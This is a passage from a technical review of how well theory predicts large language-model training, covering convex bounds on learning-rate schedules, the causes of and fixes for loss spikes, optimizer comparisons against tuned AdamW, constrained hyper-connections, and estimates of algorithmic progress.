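Schaipp and colleagues used a more elaborate bound that works for any schedule and applies to the current weights, not an average over the run. They set D and G to 1 and compared the bound with the loss curves of a language model with 210 million weights. The shapes were very similar, including the drop at the start of the cooldown. With a constant learning rate, the bound contains an extra factor that grows slowly with the length of the run, and the cooldown removes it. The bound also predicts that the best peak rate for the cosine schedule is about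 twice that for warmup-stable-decay, which agrees with earlier experiments.

They then used the bound to make training decisions. In one experiment, they had tuned the learning rate for 50,000 steps and wanted to extend the run. They calculated from the theory that the constant rate should be reduced to 52.5% of its value for a run twice as long, and to 37.5% for one four times as long. Compared with leaving the rate unchanged, this lowered the final loss by about 0.01, which would otherwise have taken 6% to 7% more training.

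In another experiment, they calculated that the best learning rate changes by a factor of about two if the rate declines over the whole run instead of only the last fifth. A search over learning rates for a model with 124 million weights gave almost the same factor, and the calculation was also right for other cooldown lengths. This agreement is better evidence than the small gain in loss, because the researchers had calculated a whole curve of ratios without training any models.

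### Why this is puzzling

The loss of a neural network is not convex. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer of a trained network, along with all their connections, changes its position in the space of weights but not the function it computes, so its loss stays the same. If the loss were convex, every network on the straight line between the original and swapped weights would be at least as good. But at the midpoint the two neurons are identical, so the network in effect has one fewer neuron and will normally do worse.

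The theory also assumes plain SGD, while the experiments used AdamW. The bound is only an upper limit, so the real loss curve could have had a completely different shape. Schaipp and colleagues say they have "no explanation" for why the bound fits so well.

There are partial answers. The derivation above uses convexity only to relate the gradient to the direction of w*, so the loss needs to look convex only along the path training takes. *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (Bu, Xu and Mao, 2026) makes this point and cites experiments in which most of the negative curvature fades early in training. The bound also puts no limit on sharpness, so it doesn't conflict with the edge of stability.

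Another possibility is that convexity has little to do with the bound's success. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), Qiu and colleagues used a simple model of gradient noise to predict the loss curves of image models under several schedules. One fitted constant was enough for all the schedules, model sizes and run lengths they tried. In such a model, the loss falls during the cooldown because smaller steps let less noise into the weights. The convex bound may work because its second term happens to describe this noise.

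### Tests on larger models

Bu and colleagues kept the form of the bound but fitted its constants to training runs, so D and G no longer represented a distance and a gradient size. If the peak learning rate shrinks as 1/√T, the final loss should equal a floor plus a constant divided by √T. This held for models with up to 7 billion weights. The formula extrapolated to runs about 80 times longer, and a learning rate tuned on a model with 100 million weights worked on one 70 times larger.

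Bu's team also fitted the formula to the Chinchilla runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered, and it matched closely. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team gave each model size its own floor and slope. With that freedom, the formula can fit even though its data penalty shrinks with an exponent of 0.5, while Besiroglu and colleagues had obtained 0.366 from the same runs. The theory's rule for the learning rate is also uncertain. It predicts an exponent of 0.5, but other groups have measured exponents from 0.125 to 0.70.

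*ScheduleFree+* (2026), which studies a training method that needs no schedule, also found that the loss falls as 1/√t after an initial period. For a model with 500 million weights trained on 500 billion tokens, the early losses predicted the later ones very accurately.

The largest test came in November 2026, when *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) combined the convex theory with an ordinary scaling law and with collapse, the tendency of normalized loss curves to coincide. The paper applied this combination to Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 80 billion of them for each token. The forecast used much smaller models and the first 3 of the large run's 95 saved checkpoints, all from before 23% of training, and extrapolated by a factor of about 130 in compute. The predicted loss was off by 0.34% on average over the remaining checkpoints, and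 by less than 0.3% at the end.

The forecast was impressively accurate, but it was made after the run, and the convex theory explains only part of its accuracy. The predicted final loss depended heavily on a scaling law that Microsoft had already fitted. Microsoft's learning rate scaled with run length to the power of −0.573, so a run ten times as long would use 27% of the original rate, compared with 32% under the theory.

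The match between the curves is also little evidence about the theory's learning-rate rule. Bu and colleagues found that curves collapsed in another family of models whose learning rate shrank as 1/T, and they conclude that keeping weight decay's timescale at a fixed share of the run is enough to produce the collapse.

### Prediction with and without a mechanism

The convex theory is a counterexample to the claim that prediction requires understanding. Researchers have used it to choose learning rates and to help forecast the loss curve of a very large model, without knowing why it applies to neural networks. It also differs from ordinary curve fitting, because Schaipp and colleagues calculated the factor of two between schedules before they measured it, using a theorem derived for a different kind of problem.

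The edge of stability has a much better explanation but is less useful to someone training a language model today. Its explanation also came after its discovery, since experimenters found the threshold in networks two years before anyone explained self-stabilization. Simon and colleagues, who hope for a full mechanics of learning, still list the edge of stability beside scaling laws as a simple empirical law.

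Knowing the mechanism behind a prediction can help a developer work out whether it still holds when conditions change, but only to a degree. The threshold calculation, for example, gave the right new level for momentum, but researchers still needed experiments to find most of the limits of central flows. The convex theory is even less help, because nobody knows which property of networks makes it work or which change to a recipe might remove that property.

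The invented team could not have used either theory to predict how its new optimizer would do at 10 billion weights. Changing the optimizer changes the constants in the convex formula, so the team would have to train models to measure them again. Schaipp and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can't explain differences in performance between optimizers. The central flow for RMSProp comes closer to explaining them, because it identifies one thing that makes an optimizer fast, which is steering toward regions where it can take larger steps. Cohen and colleagues suggest designing new optimizers around this effect, but their evidence for it comes from small networks trained without random batches.

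## Loss spikes in large training runs

Cohen and colleagues could calculate in advance the sharpness at which a small network's training would start to oscillate. Developers of large models have no such threshold for *loss spikes*, the sudden jumps in training loss that interrupt long runs. Most spikes last a few steps and do little harm, but some ruin the model unless someone intervenes.

Developers usually intervene without knowing what caused a spike. Google's 2022 language model PaLM had about 20 spikes. As Farid recounts, its engineers restarted from an earlier saved copy of the model and skipped some of the data. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a similar but automated method used for Ling, a Chinese model with 300 billion weights. When the program detects a spike, it skips the weight update and mixes the data back in at random later. The developers found that this helped, but that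 spikes are hard to eliminate completely. The worst ones lasted many steps and sometimes pushed the model's test scores down almost to chance.

### Forty rollbacks in one run

*K2-Horizon* records spikes in unusual detail, because the K2 Team counted them even on stretches of training that it later threw away. The team counted a spike whenever the loss at a step exceeded its median over the preceding 1% of the run by more than five times the usual fluctuation.

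The training program saved a checkpoint, a full copy of the model and the optimizer, about every 250 steps. In the table, a *rollback* means going back to a checkpoint before the latest one. The largest model trained in two phases, each with a different mixture of data.

| Model (weights) | Steps | Spikes in the final run | Spikes on discarded stretches | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
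|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 3.9 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 1.2 |
| 36 billion (4 billion active) | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 375 billion, first phase | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 13.8 |
| 375 billion, second phase | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 4.6 |

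The largest model needed 40 rollbacks, and the longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens. In the first phase of training, 69% of the spikes occurred in steps that the team later discarded, so those spikes never affected the finished model. That share is somewhat inflated, because a spike that recurs whenever the program replays the same steps counts each time.

Neither size nor data is enough to explain the differences between models. The 7-billion-weight and 32-billion-weight models trained on identical batches in the same order, but the smaller one needed 43 rollbacks and the larger one needed 13.

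The team also looked for a warning sign in the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient. When the norm was one standard deviation higher than usual over the previous ten steps, the odds of a spike rose by a factor of 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second. The norm 11 to 100 steps beforehand did not measurably predict a spike. The team suspects that the rise in the last ten steps may be part of the spike itself, in which case a developer could not use it to prevent one.

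The loss rose from 0.9 to roughly 18 near step 199,555, then jumped again at almost the same place after the program restarted from step 199,500. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there or within the next four steps. A rollback to step 196,000 finally got the run past this point, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. Near step 200,520, the program resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 let training continue.

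The model was presumably trained on the same text in every replay, yet going back further helped, so the text can't have been the whole cause. The saved weights can't have been the whole cause either, because one of the six attempts succeeded.

The learning rate probably matters too. In *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an earlier model with 70 billion weights, the same team lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, and the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. Five of the six K2-Horizon models kept the learning rate at its peak, and only 43% to 67% of each model's spikes came that early. The sixth followed a cosine curve, and 91% of its spikes did. The team thinks the constant rate is the likely reason, but these models also differ in other ways. If the team is right, a constant rate makes a run easy to extend but also prolongs the period in which spikes are likely.

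Small tests did help with one setting. A badly chosen AdamW timescale made spikes more frequent in small models, so the team tuned the timescale for K2-V2 with stability in mind.

### Why skipping the data is not a cure

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, examined individual tokens during loss spikes. They provoked spikes in a model with 162 million weights by setting the learning rate far above normal. At the peak of one spike, the model's worst prediction came after a passage ending in "Command". The correct next token was "ery", as in "Commandery", but the model put nearly all its probability on "ible". The loss on that token was 610, whereas a token given a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma and kept the same target, the loss fell to 12.7.

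Chen and colleagues tried to exclude such examples by ignoring the worst 0.2% of tokens. The visible spikes disappeared, but the model learned less well overall. Skipping a whole batch and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed the next spike. Similarly, PaLM's engineers had found that the batches that came before a spike caused no trouble when replayed from a different checkpoint. Chen and colleagues conclude that particular text can trigger a spike, but that the underlying instability is in the weights and the optimizer's running averages.

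To prevent loss spikes, a developer needs to know which internal quantity is going wrong. Researchers have found two good candidates, both of them logits.

### Attention logits and a forecast that came true

An attention logit determines how much one token draws on another. The model uses *softmax* to turn a token's attention logits into shares, taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 2 and 1 give shares of 73% and 27%. If both logits become 20 times larger, the first share is almost 100%. Small changes in the logits then barely affect the shares, so the gradient is close to zero and training can barely correct the logits.

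Google researchers ran into this while training an image model with 22 billion weights. They saw the attention logits growing until attention collapsed onto single items. This diagnosis led them to QK-norm, which rescales queries and keys to stop that growth.

Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* that small models can have the same problem. They trained small transformers with peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3, and at the high rates the attention logits grew in the same way. Without QK-norm, the lowest learning rate that caused failure fell as the models got bigger, so a learning rate that is safe in a proxy run can be unsafe in the full run. With QK-norm, a model with 1.2 billion weights trained successfully even at 0.3. QK-norm was still needed when they used μP.

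They traced the growth to the queries and keys becoming larger, not better aligned. A logit is the dot product of a query and a key, so doubling the size of both quadruples it.

Next they tried to forecast a failure, in four steps:

1. They recorded the largest attention logit in the first layer after 2,000 training steps, for several model sizes and learning rates.
2. They noticed that every run in which it exceeded 10,000 had failed.
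3. For each learning rate, they fitted a quadratic curve to the relation between this logit and model size. At a rate of 0.01, the curve passed 10,000 at the next size up, 4.8 billion weights.
4. They trained that model, and it failed. The fit had also closely predicted the size of the logit.

For this forecast, Wortsman and colleagues used the mechanism to decide what to measure, and took the fitted curve and the threshold from earlier runs. A separate experiment made the threshold more credible. They set the attention logits of a model with 10 million weights to fixed sizes. The loss got worse at around 1,000, and at 10,000 it was higher than that of a model with no attention or other layers between its input and output.

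This is still only one forecast, for one step up in size. The learning rate was 25 times the K2 Team's rate for its 3.7-billion-weight model, and the model that failed lacked QK-norm, which would have prevented the failure anyway. But a developer could have used such a curve to foresee the failure and avoid paying for the run, which a curve fitted to the loss would not have allowed.

Wortsman and colleagues also used internal measurements to look for problems that were not yet well documented. Adam adds a tiny constant, normally 10^−8, to the number it divides by, mainly to avoid dividing by zero. The typical gradient shrank toward the size of this constant as models and learning rates got larger. If the gradient fell below it, the constant would make the weight updates too small. Lowering the constant to 10^−15 improved the loss of a model with 4.8 billion weights, trained at a learning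 rate of 0.3. Their explanation for the shrinking gradient is that the signals inside larger networks may grow, and the final normalization layer then passes back a proportionally smaller gradient.

### Clipping the attention logits

Attention logits became a problem again when developers switched to the newer Muon optimizer. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a remedy called *QK-Clip*. After each update, the training program checks the largest logit in every attention head, a unit that computes its own set of attention shares. If that logit is above a limit, the program shrinks the head's query and key weights to bring the logit back down. Like QK-norm, QK-Clip acts directly on a quantity that developers had seen growing.

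Kimi K2's developer used this kind of clipping and reported no loss spikes in training on 15.5 trillion tokens. K2-Horizon's run, by contrast, had 40 rollbacks. The two runs differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how many spikes the clipping prevented.

The Motif developers found that the method did not work unchanged on their architecture, in which several query heads share one set of keys. In early experiments, clipping repeatedly shrank the shared key weights faster than training could restore them, driving them toward zero. The developers then accounted for the sharing when dividing the shrinkage between queries and keys. Because they knew what clipping was supposed to do, they could see why it had gone wrong and adjust it, whereas someone who had only copied a successful recipe might have abandoned it.

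### Output logits and a harmless drift

The other logits that cause trouble are the last layer's scores for the possible next tokens, which a softmax turns into probabilities. PaLM's engineers found that these output logits could drift far from zero. Their solution was *z-loss*, an extra penalty that the training program adds to the ordinary loss:

0.0001 × (log Z)²,

where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the output logits. If the logits drift far up or down together, log Z moves away from zero and the penalty grows.

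Wortsman and colleagues reproduced this drift too. In a model with only 2.4 million weights, the output logits became very negative toward the end of training and the run failed. Without weight decay, this happened at every size they tested, and z-loss prevented it.

So developers knew what was drifting and could stop it, but they didn't know why the drift did damage. Chen and colleagues wanted to explain this, and they concentrated on *time-bomb spikes*, their term for failures that come late in a run and from which it never recovers. Such a run looks healthy until the developer has used most of the computing budget.

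The drift begins with Adam. The last layer keeps a list of weights for each token, and a token's logit is the product of its list with the model's internal state, h. The gradient for token i's list is

(pᵢ − yᵢ)h,

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave that token, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The probabilities add up to 1 and so do the y values, which means that the gradients for the whole vocabulary add up to zero. Under SGD, the average of all the lists therefore stays where it is.

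Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is correct. The gradients are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 times h, which sum to zero. But Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size. If this turned them into −1, 1 and 1, they would sum to 1, and the update would move the average list. Felix and Tobias Stollenwerk traced the drift to this effect in 2025. A higher learning rate makes each move larger, and a longer run lets more moves add up.

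In exact arithmetic, adding the same number c to every logit should not affect training. It multiplies every exponential by e^c, and this factor cancels when the softmax divides by the total, so the probabilities and gradients stay the same.

However, computers round numbers, and most developers do the bulk of their calculations in BF16, a 16-bit format with only about eight bits of precision. Between 1 and 2, neighboring BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart. Between 1,024 and 2,048, they are 8 apart. Suppose two tokens have logits of 0 and 1, which gives them probabilities of 27% and 73%. If both logits drift down by 1,025, they become −1,025 and −1,024. BF16 rounds both to −1,024, and the probabilities become 50% each. No later step can recover the lost difference. Whether rounding distorts the probabilities therefore depends on how large the average logit is compared with the differences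 between logits.

### Testing the explanation

Chen and colleagues first showed that such failures occur in long runs. They trained models with 404 million weights on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times what the 20-token rule recommends. They used the same seven learning rates as Wortsman and colleagues. Two runs had nearly identical losses for most of training. Then the loss of the run with the higher learning rate began to rise and did not recover, while its output logits grew faster and faster.

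They tested the role of rounding by training models with 28 million weights on 16 billion tokens. Only the precision of the last layer varied. In the 32-bit setting, that layer stored and multiplied its numbers in 32 bits. In the mixed setting, which is standard for large models, it stored 32-bit weights but rounded them to BF16 for the calculation. In the pure BF16 setting, it also stored them in BF16. The table gives the number of failed runs out of five for each combination they tested.

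| Precision of the last layer | Rate 0.001 | Rate 0.003 | Rate 0.01 | Rate 0.03 | Rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Mixed | – | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Pure BF16 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The output logits also grew in the 32-bit runs, which stayed stable, so growth alone was not enough to cause a failure. In the less precise runs, the researchers recalculated the logits in 32 bits and compared them with the ones the model was using. The difference grew by orders of magnitude before each failure.

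The explanation also led to a new fix. Since the drift comes from Adam's rescaling, the last layer was trained using SGD with momentum, and everything else still used AdamW. This prevented the failures in the 28-million-weight models, as did z-loss and a method that subtracts the average list after every update. All three kept the rounding error small. In the 404-million-weight models, every version that used AdamW in the last layer failed at the highest learning rate, while the one that used SGD there remained stable.

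Changing only the precision is a good test, and the result is strong evidence that rounding is involved. But error in the logits doesn't seem to be the whole mechanism, at least at the precision that most developers use. In another experiment, they replaced the usual softmax calculation with a version that avoids a different rounding error that affects the gradients. In the mixed setting, this prevented any failure within the length of the run, even though the logits and their rounding error kept growing. In pure BF16, it only delayed the failures.

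It is also uncertain how much of this applies to production runs. The researchers varied precision only in their smallest models, and the clearest results came at a learning rate of 0.1, which is 250 times the rate used for K2-Horizon's model with 3.7 billion weights. They trained without weight decay, a technique that delays these failures. They acknowledge that spikes in large models under normal settings may behave differently.

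Developers had been using z-loss for about four years before this study. To use it, they needed to know only that the output logits were drifting, not why the drift was dangerous. The explanation, unlike the fix alone, predicts that failures should come sooner with lower precision, a higher learning rate or a longer run. All three predictions held in the small models. A developer planning to train in 8-bit numbers, which Chen and colleagues did not test, therefore has reason to watch the output logits more closely.

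*InfiX-V1* (2026) attributes most of the loss spikes in a large mixture-of-experts model to insufficient numerical precision and extreme internal values. Calculating token positions in BF16 caused noticeably more spikes early in training. Rounding could also give two experts the same score, so that the model sent a token to the wrong one.

### DeepSeek's unexplained fixes

DeepSeek had serious trouble with loss spikes in its 2026 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion weights and trained on 33 trillion tokens. The company reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that rollbacks got training going again but did not stop the spikes from recurring. Its engineers noticed that spikes always coincided with extreme values in the expert layers, and that the router, which assigns tokens to experts, seemed to make these values worse.

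They found two methods that worked. One, *Anticipatory Routing*, chooses the experts for each token using a copy of the model's weights from some steps earlier, so that the router and the rest of the network no longer change together. This adds about 20% to the training time while it is on, so the program turns it on only after a spike and a short rollback, and later turns it off. The other method caps certain values inside the experts at 10.

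DeepSeek says that a comprehensive theoretical understanding of why the methods work "remains an open question". Its engineers knew where the extreme values appeared and chose methods aimed at them, but they had no theory from which they could work out in advance how old the router's copy should be or whether 10 was the right limit. They learned by experimenting on models that were very expensive to train.

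InfiX's developers added a similar limit only after spikes had appeared during the run. The loss rose briefly, then fell below that of a run without the limit. This comparison makes it more likely that the method helps, but it doesn't explain where the extreme values come from.

The K2 Team instead used a calculation to choose its normalization method. The usual normalization layer gives a token's list of internal numbers a typical size of 1, but a single number in a list of length d can still be as large as √d. For a list of 4,096 numbers, that maximum is 64, and dividing the list into four groups and normalizing each one separately lowers it to 32. The team says this substantially improved stability. The model with 7 billion weights used this method and still needed 43 rollbacks, so limiting the size of these numbers evidently doesn't rule out spikes that start elsewhere.

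### Are spikes crossings of a stability boundary?

Growing logits explain some failures well, but Wortsman and colleagues note that the failures they reproduced are slow divergences. The many brief spikes in K2-Horizon's record may have another cause. The leading candidate is the edge of stability, where training becomes unstable because the sharpness has passed 2/η.

Adam has a similar threshold, but it applies to the curvature after Adam's rescaling. Wortsman and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, describe two ways a run that crosses it can become stable again. The loss surface can flatten, which tends to produce a spike, or Adam's running average of squared gradients can rise, which makes Adam's updates smaller and avoids a spike. If that average covers many past steps, it rises too slowly and the surface has to flatten instead. This would explain why several groups got rid of spikes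 by shortening the average.

However, K2-Horizon's models spiked even though they already used a fairly short average, with a setting of 0.95, which corresponds to about 20 steps. The lack of adjustable scaling factors in normalization layers is another partial explanation. Chen and colleagues found that fast spikes largely disappeared in a model with 162 million weights when its normalization layers had these factors, but DeepSeek's models have them and still spiked.

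Farid illustrates a related possibility with a two-weight model. Training starts in a part of a loss valley where the walls are too steep for the learning rate. The weights bounce from wall to wall and the loss rises tenfold in two steps, but the bouncing also moves the weights along the valley to a gentler part, where the loss settles. Researchers call this a *catapult*. Farid lists as an open problem whether spikes in large runs are catapults, crossings of the stability boundary or escapes from one region of low loss into another.

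To find out, someone would have to measure the curvature just before a spike in a large model. That takes a lot of compute, and researchers can use the gradient norm to predict a spike at most ten steps ahead. A spike that recurs on replay, like the one near step 199,540, would be a good test case because researchers would know which steps to measure.

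## Whether new optimizers and architectures keep their advantage at scale

The DeepSeek models that had so much trouble with loss spikes also used a newer optimizer and a new way of connecting layers. DeepSeek's published tests of the new connections went up to 27 billion weights, and the larger of the two models has 1.6 trillion. The invented team's optimizer helped at 10 million weights, but like any change tested only on smaller models, it might help more, less or not at all at 10 billion. Nobody has a good count of how often each outcome occurs, partly because developers rarely publish the changes that failed. But researchers have measured a few changes at several model sizes, and in some cases they also know what caused the gain.

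### Optimizers against a well-tuned AdamW

By 2025, many papers had claimed that their optimizers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, yet most developers still used AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested these claims by comparing AdamW with ten alternatives. They measured speed by the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens to reach a loss that another optimizer reaches with 10 billion, the speed-up is 1.4.

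Many of the earlier papers copied AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe. When Wen and colleagues tuned only the learning rate in that recipe for a model with 100 million weights, AdamW became up to twice as fast. An optimizer that was twice as fast as AdamW with the copied settings might therefore have no advantage over a properly tuned AdamW.

To make the comparison fair, they tuned every optimizer separately, in three phases:

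1. They changed one hyperparameter at a time and kept the new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no change helped. They repeated this for six combinations of model size and amount of text, with models of 130 million to 520 million weights.
2. They picked out the hyperparameters whose best values depended on scale, and tuned only those for six more combinations.
3. They fitted formulas to the best values and used them to choose settings for models with 1.2 billion weights. For AdamW, they checked the formulas with a full search at that size, which improved the loss by no more than 0.003.

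In one AdamW search, a longer warmup lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and a smaller batch lowered it to 3.263. A careless researcher could easily have credited a gain of that size to a new optimizer.

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The best ones, including Muon, use matrix operations to rescale the gradient of a whole layer, whereas AdamW rescales the gradient of each weight separately. They were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 130 million weights, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, the speedup no longer improved test results, and Muon averaged 66.98 on ten benchmarks while AdamW averaged 67.15. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

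Separate tuning mattered because similar optimizers can need very different settings. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW, so a test that gives both the same value puts at least one at a disadvantage. Comparing optimizers before training ended could also mislead, because their loss curves sometimes crossed while the learning rate was falling.

Tuning the baseline optimizer does not guarantee a fair comparison. Sophia's developers, who claimed a twofold speed-up over AdamW, did tune AdamW's learning rate. But according to Wen and colleagues, the developers' program did not fully shuffle the training text, which greatly lowered AdamW's best learning rate. With shuffled text, Sophia gave no significant speed-up for models under 500 million weights.

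A developer who learns that a gain came from a badly tuned baseline can predict, without training a large model, that the gain will disappear. The part of the gain that remained after tuning is harder to forecast, because Wen and colleagues measured its decline in models from 130 million to 1.2 billion weights but did not explain it.

### Muon, from theory to trillion-weight models

The weights of a layer form a matrix, and the gradient for that matrix combines many separate directions of change, a few of them usually much stronger than the rest. Muon averages recent gradients and then brings all these directions to about the same strength, so that the weights also move along the weak ones. It does this with matrix multiplications alone. In a simplified version, each round turns a strength s into 1.5s − 0.5s³, so a strength of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Muon uses five rounds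 of a slightly longer formula. The idea grew out of theoretical work on rescaling gradients with matrices. Its justification is that, among all updates that stretch no input by more than a fixed amount, this one lowers the loss fastest, judging by the gradient alone. The evidence that it was worth using came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model with 124 million weights to a set loss in the shortest time, where Muon set a record in 2024. The contest offers some protection against weak baselines, since anyone can retune the old recipe and submit it, but it provides no evidence about larger models.

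Developers of much larger models have since adopted Muon. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek used it for most of the weights in both of its 2026 models, which have 284 billion and 1.6 trillion weights, and kept AdamW for the embedding layer, the last layer and the normalization layers. The company credits Muon with faster and more stable training. The smaller model beat DeepSeek's previous one on most benchmarks while using 13 billion weights per token instead of 37 billion. But DeepSeek also changed the architecture and the data, so this result can't show how much Muon contributed.

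These models don't necessarily contradict the forecast that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion weights. That forecast was for models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, and Wen and colleagues found that the lead of Muon and similar optimizers grew with more training text. Muon gained less from the extra text than Soap and Kron, two other matrix-based optimizers, which overtook it at around 160 tokens per weight.

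Batch size may also matter. Another group had ranked Muon below optimizers that average out noise in the gradient. Wen and colleagues think this was largely because that group's most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of 100,000 tokens or fewer, while their own used at least 400,000. Small batches produce noisier gradients, which favor an optimizer designed to reduce noise. If this explanation is right, the ranking should shift toward Muon as batches grow, and DeepSeek's largest batches held 94 million tokens. This partly understood mechanism therefore gives some reason to trust Muon at that scale, while a line fitted to small runs gives none. A proper test would require two very large runs that differ only in the optimizer.

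### Hyper-connections and the growing signal

The new connections in DeepSeek's models have a much clearer history. In most large networks, each layer adds its result to its input:

x(l+1) = x(l) + F(x(l)),

where x(l) is the signal entering layer l and F is what the layer computes. This is called a *residual connection*. It carries the original signal forward unchanged through any number of layers, which helps keep training stable.

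*Hyper-connections*, which date from 2024, split this path into several parallel streams, typically four, and let the model learn how to mix them:

x(l+1) = H(l) x(l) + the layer's contribution.

Here H(l) is a four-by-four matrix that determines how much of each old stream goes into each new one. In preliminary experiments at DeepSeek, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025, *mHC*) found that this mixing lowered the loss by 0.022. Also learning how each layer reads from the streams and writes to them brought the total reduction to 0.027. The extra arithmetic was negligible.

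When Xie and colleagues trained a model with 27 billion weights, the loss surged unexpectedly at around step 12,000 and the gradient became unstable. This may be because, as the equation shows, each layer multiplies the signal by its own mixing matrix, so the effects compound. If every layer made the signal 14% larger, it would be 3.7 times its original size after 10 layers and about 2,600 times after 60, so a shallow model might train stably where a deep one would not. They measured how much all the model's mixing matrices together could amplify a signal, and found that the factor peaked at about 3,000, compared with exactly 1 for ordinary residual connections.

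Their solution was to allow only mixing matrices with no negative entries in which every row and every column adds up to 1. With two streams, such a matrix might be

| | From stream 1 | From stream 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To stream 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| To stream 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If the streams carry the values 10 and 2, mixing changes them to 7.6 and 4.4, which still add up to 12. Each new value is a weighted average of the old ones, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so the limit holds at any depth.

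To enforce the constraint, the training program makes every entry positive, then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. This meets the constraint only approximately, but it reduced the largest amplification from about 3,000 to about 1.6. The constrained version's final loss was 0.021 lower than the ordinary model's, and the method added 6.7% to the training time. The table gives scores on four of the eight benchmarks that Xie and colleagues used.

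| Version of the 27-billion-weight model | BBH (reasoning) | GSM8K (school math) | MATH (competition math) | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual connections | 43.8 | 46.7 | 22.0 | 59.0 |
| Hyper-connections | 48.9 | 53.2 | 26.4 | 63.0 |
| Constrained hyper-connections | 51.0 | 53.8 | 26.0 | 63.4 |

A difference of 0.021 in loss is small compared with the variation there can be between otherwise identical models. But the constrained version also did better at 3 billion and 9 billion weights, and its advantage shrank only slightly as the models grew, which makes the evidence stronger. The unconstrained version beat the ordinary one on all eight benchmarks despite its surge, so the instability had not cancelled the benefit at 27 billion weights. The main reason for the constraint was therefore the danger of a worse failure in a larger model.

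This is probably the best example so far of a mechanism that helped a developer scale up a change. The compounding follows from the equation, so someone could have foreseen the danger before training any large model, though not how severe it would be with the learned matrices. The constraint's guarantee is also better than a trend fitted to three sizes because it holds at any depth.

But the guarantee covers only the size of the signal. DeepSeek still had to train models to find out how much the constrained connections would lower the loss. The guarantee also doesn't cover instability that starts elsewhere, such as the loss spikes that DeepSeek's engineers linked to the expert layers. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, a follow-up paper from 2026, argues that the constraint restores stability but limits what the mixing can express, and proposes a different constraint.

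### Which changes account for past progress

Individual cases like these can't show what is typical. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked more broadly and tried to explain a well-known estimate that better methods made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, meaning that the same performance took 1/22,000 of the compute.

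They began with a small transformer and removed one improvement at a time, such as newer normalization or the newer way of encoding token positions. Most of these changes had given less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlapped, so although multiplying the separate estimates gave a 21.7-fold gain over an older kind of network, the combined gain was only 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs, the total gain at small scale stayed under 100-fold.

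Further experiments tested whether gains change with scale, using models of 1.6 million to 29 million weights. One compared a modern transformer with a version that lacked most of the improvements made since 2017. Both improved at nearly the same rate as they grew, so these improvements gave about the same gain at every size. The difference between Adam and SGD also stayed about the same across sizes.

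Transformers differed much more from the networks they had replaced. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to bring the loss within 3.4 of its estimated floor, and 29 times as much to bring it within 2.5. A researcher with only enough compute for the first comparison would have seen a good improvement but would not have known that it would keep growing.

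The other change whose value grows with compute is the switch to the Chinchilla rule for splitting compute between model size and training text, which replaced a rule from 2020. No new experiment was necessary to show this, because one can calculate from the scaling law how much compute the 2020 rule wastes at any budget.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to 1.3×10^22 operations, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023. Because gains multiply, they used logarithms to calculate each change's contribution.

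| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| From the 2020 rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

On this estimate, two changes account for 88% of the progress. If so, anyone relying on small tests would underrate the most valuable changes the most. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might even look harmful in a small model and help only in a large one.

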